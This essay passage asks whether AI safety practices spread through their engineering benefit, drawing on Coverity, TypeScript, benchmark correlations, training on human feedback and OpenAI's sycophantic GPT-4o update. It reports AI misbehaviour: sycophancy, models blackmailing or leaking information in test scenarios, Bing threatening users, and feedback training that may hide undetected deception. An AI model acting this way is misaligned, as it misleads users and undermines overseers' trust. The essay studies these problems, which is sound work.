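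Supporters also cite process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. They credit it with making o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, much more resistant to jailbreaks, but OpenAI's public documents on o1 didn't confirm that the company had used the method. Of ten further examples that supporters listed in 2025, several make models reason better or criticise answers more accurately, and one reduces a positive alignment tax. Fewer mistakes are welcome, but a model that is better at mathematics isn't obviously less likely to deceive anyone. The supporters themselves think such methods are very unlikely to be enough for systems far more capable than people.

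Whether a tax is negative also depends on what the safe model is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is worth 100 to its users before training on human feedback. Training it only to be helpful raises its value to 150, and also training it to refuse dangerous requests lowers that to 145. The safe version is worth 45 more than the untrained model, so the tax looks negative. But it is worth 5 less than the version trained only to be helpful, which a company could build instead. Competition therefore gives the company a reason to train the model to be helpful, but not to add the refusals.

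### What Coverity left out

The makers of Coverity, the commercial analyser whose reports Linux developers assessed, trimmed the tool to suit users. Coverity began as a university research tool, went on sale in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, the company's own account, describes what its developers gave up.

The tool's developers never tried to prove that a program had no faults. The tool could skip code that led to many false alarms, sometimes whole files. The developers dropped some analyses because users might not understand the reports. For many years they also gave up on checks for concurrency errors, which can occur when several tasks use the same data at once. These errors were not too difficult to find, but they were difficult to explain to many users. When the developers had to choose between finding more bugs and raising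 fewer false alarms, they typically chose fewer false alarms.

They had good commercial reasons. In their experience, people began to ignore the tool if more than 30 percent of its reports were false, and a customer might dismiss it if the first three reports were false. Google's 10 percent limit on useless review comments comes from the same concern. Missed faults usually did Coverity no commercial harm, because nobody saw them. The main exceptions were sales trials, in which some customers planted bugs in their own code or checked whether the tool could find a bug that had recently caused them trouble.

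Customers sometimes objected when the tool improved. At one company, version 2.4 found about 2,400 errors, and the staff fixed about 1,200. The company then upgraded to version 3.6, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious, both because the count had gone up and because the earlier version had missed so many errors. Some customers stopped upgrading, which guaranteed that their error counts would keep falling. Coverity tried to keep the change in reported errors below 5 percent with each release.

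A trimmed tool can still prevent serious harm. One of Coverity's best finds was another flaw in the X Window System, where a missing pair of parentheses in a security check let any local user take full control of the machine. The analysis rule that caught it was very simple, and its author had written it as a quick exercise while learning Coverity's software. An analyser that misses many faults but runs at 700 companies may well prevent more harm than a thorough one that hardly anyone uses. But during the years when Coverity left out concurrency errors, it gave those companies no help with them, however dangerous they were.

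### Why TypeScript isn't sound

TypeScript's designers made a similar trade. In a sound type system, every value in a program that passes the type checker matches its declared type. TypeScript's official design goals list a sound or "provably correct" type system as a non-goal and call for a balance between correctness and productivity.

This code shows one of the gaps:

```ts
const prices: number[] = [4, 7, 9];
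const labels: (number | string)[] = prices;
labels.push("free");
```

The first line declares `prices` as a list of numbers. The second gives the same list another name, with a type that also allows text, and the third uses that name to add "free". TypeScript accepts all three lines, so `prices` now contains text even though its type allows only numbers. A later line that formats every price to two decimal places would pass the type checker and then crash when it runs.

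*Understanding TypeScript*, by Bierman, Abadi and Torgersen, explains that JavaScript programmers already relied on patterns that a strict checker would forbid. TypeScript had to accept those patterns to be usable with popular libraries. The paper describes the result as more than adequate for catching many bugs and for code completion, but perhaps not for security, where people need precise guarantees.

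*Safe & Efficient Gradual Typing for TypeScript* (Rastogi, Swamy and colleagues, 2014) showed that a sound version was technically possible, using a prototype with stricter rules and some extra checks while the program runs. But another of TypeScript's design goals is to add no run-time overhead, which rules out such checks.

Microsoft's *Ten Years of TypeScript* (2022) reports that millions of developers use the language. It mostly credits TypeScript's community, but also describes compatibility with existing JavaScript as a way to reach developers who doubted the value of types. Nobody has compared TypeScript with an equally convenient version that guaranteed type safety, so it is uncertain how much omitting that guarantee helped the language spread. Rust kept its guarantee of memory safety and still spread within Google, but Google had adopted it for security.

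### How much selection could cost

A calculation shows how much safety might be lost when engineers choose practices for their engineering benefit. Suppose that engineering benefit and safety value are each normally distributed across all possible safety practices, with a correlation of 0.2 between them. Practices with more engineering benefit are then only slightly safer on average.

If engineers adopt the tenth of practices with the greatest engineering benefit, those practices average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean in benefit. Their average safety value is only

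0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35

standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the tenth with the greatest safety value would give 1.75. The table shows the result for other correlations.

| Correlation between benefit and safety value | Average safety value of the tenth with the most benefit | Share of them also in the top tenth for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 32% |
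| 0.8 | 1.40 | 56% |

These are assumptions. Nobody knows the real correlation, which probably differs between kinds of danger. The bell curve may also understate the problem. If a few practices prevent most of the harm, missing them allows far more harm than an average suggests.

The figure of 1.75 for practices chosen for safety is too optimistic. Nobody can observe safety value directly, so employers and governments have to rely on estimates. If their estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with true safety value, the tenth of practices they pick will average 0.88. If the correlation is only 0.2, they will do no better than engineers who ignore safety.

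The number of accidents a practice prevents also depends on how many engineers use it. Suppose that the average practice would prevent 10 accidents a year if everyone used it, with a standard deviation of 4. Practices chosen for engineering benefit would then prevent 11.4 each, and practices chosen perfectly for safety would prevent 17. The practices chosen for safety would prevent more accidents in total only if more than about two-thirds as many engineers used them. A requirement can often achieve that if compliance is easy to check, as with two-factor login, but an appeal to engineers' consciences probably can't.

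### Safety tests that improve with general ability

No one has measured the correlation for practices, but Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured a related one for AI models in *Safetywashing*. They tested whether models that are more capable in general also score better on safety tests. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety test, where 1 means the two rankings are the same and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

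| What a higher score means | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Gives better answers in conversation | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treats groups of people alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
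| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests were closely correlated with capability or with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore raise its score on such a test by training a larger model and then announce that it had made AI safer, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

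The results are partly encouraging for people who rely on engineering benefit to spread safety practices. If a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, companies will improve it anyway as they build better products. Ren and colleagues make much the same point when they advise safety researchers to work on problems that larger models won't solve. For the properties near the bottom of the table, more capable models tended to score worse, so ordinary product development can't be expected to improve them.

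A test can correlate highly with capability and still be relevant to safety. A model that repeats fewer false beliefs, for example, is less likely to mislead people. Companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, which would create a correlation even if capability itself had no effect. Some of the negative correlations hold almost by definition, because a model that knows more biology knows more that could help someone make a weapon. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety tests should assess a system's potential to cause harm, so a newer model may deserve a worse result because it can do more. If so, researchers who kept only the tests unrelated to capability might discard some of the most relevant ones.

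The models are also old, but newer tests gave similar results. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety tests for agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether they are unsafe. The link with capability depended on the scoring. The correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 on a measure that counted both safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 on the share of safe records that the model judged correctly. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have had a better official score than five of the 21 models with valid results.

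Wang and colleagues also found that the tests ranked the same models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best score of 18 models on a test of how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it was the worst at recognising safe records. A model can look safe on the first test because it is too weak to finish the task. In a separate set of fictional scenarios, more capable models were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation between capability and good behaviour was −0.44, which is fairly uncertain because it comes from only 21 models. Two of the main tests seemed to conflict among the first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the conflict disappeared when the researchers looked at 18.

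A larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), compared 53 models on 56 tests and found that safety tests with the same label often agreed only weakly. Model rankings by accuracy on a test called BBQ, a common measure of bias, were more similar to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. This accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Ren and colleagues had warned about part of BBQ two years earlier, but companies evidently still use it.

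### Training on human feedback

Training on human feedback is the best test of the argument, because companies adopted it widely and people have argued for years about what it did for safety. In its usual form, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

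σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the function used earlier for probes. The developers then train the main model to write answers with high scores.

This step can exaggerate people's tastes. If people prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one 60 percent of the time, the reward model gives the flattering answer a score about 0.4 higher. A model trained only to get the highest score would flatter every time, not 60 percent of the time. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a model, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

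Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI and still defends doing so. In his view, the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, judge its actions and to train it on their judgements. He expected this to run into trouble once people could no longer tell good actions from bad ones. But he thought researchers had to build the basic version before they could study its failures, and more ambitious proposals use many of the same parts. He also thinks others would have developed the method anyway when it became commercially important.

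The main objection is that the method made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. One critic argued that the method was the only substantial difference between OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, and ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in late 2022. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved significantly between the two releases. He thought ChatGPT made such an impression because it was built as a conversational assistant, was easy for many people to try, and revealed progress they hadn't noticed. He guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen.

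Both were guessing, and they disagreed mainly about whether training on examples of good conversations would have worked just as well. The critic's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in early 2023 and had apparently not been trained on human feedback. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Either way, companies adopted the method because it improved their products. If the critic is right, the negative alignment tax did some harm in this case, because the usefulness that spread the method also sped up the race to build more powerful systems.

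The method may also hide problems. It teaches a model to avoid behaviour that people recognise as bad, so a model that misbehaves in ways they can't recognise may look well aligned. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without it, or deliberately use weak judges and check the results with stronger ones. That works for researchers who look for hidden problems, but a company satisfied with its product's behaviour has less reason to look.

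### An update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. OpenAI thought this had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, though other changes in the update may also have contributed. The company's usual evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update after weighing the testers'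 impressions against the good results, because its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have tested their concern.

The update was a success by ordinary commercial standards until its effects became obvious. Trial users preferred it, so a company that went only by their preferences would have kept it. The case also fits what Ren and colleagues had found earlier, that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic, which suggests that OpenAI couldn't have counted on a stronger model to solve the problem.

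However, OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. Within two days of the full release, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on the Monday. It then said that it would add evaluations for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even if its metrics looked good. Commercial pressure probably helped, because the failure was easy to see and embarrassed the company. If the update had instead made the model slightly more willing to deceive people in ways they couldn't detect, users would not have known to complain.

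### Whether weak tools can be strengthened later

People who favour engineering benefit can accept much of this and still argue that a partial tool is a good start. Coverity's history gives them some support. Its developers found that static analysis became much easier to sell as more programmers knew someone who used it. They describe giving up concurrency checks as a past decision, and a brief remark in their account suggests that Coverity was supporting such checks again by 2009.

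TypeScript has also become stricter for those who want it. TypeScript's *Soundness* describes an option that closes one gap in the type system, and a team can switch it on without learning a new language. Similarly, training on human feedback left companies with skilled staff and software they can use for other kinds of safety training. A company that had to build both from nothing after a disaster would lose valuable time.

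But the people who use a weak tool can also make it harder to introduce a stronger one. Coverity's customers resisted upgrades that found more errors, and TypeScript's developers promise not to break much existing code, which makes it hard to close every gap in its type checking by default. AI companies may face the same difficulty if a better safety evaluation suddenly makes all their models look worse.

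Toolmakers also need a reason to strengthen their tools. Facebook's engineers wanted concurrency checks because concurrency errors were taking up their time, and OpenAI added evaluations for sycophancy after a public failure. Neither pressure exists for a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone who uses the product. An employer, a government or a research funder can supply the reason by paying for the stronger tool or requiring it, and either would be cheaper if engineers already used a weak version.
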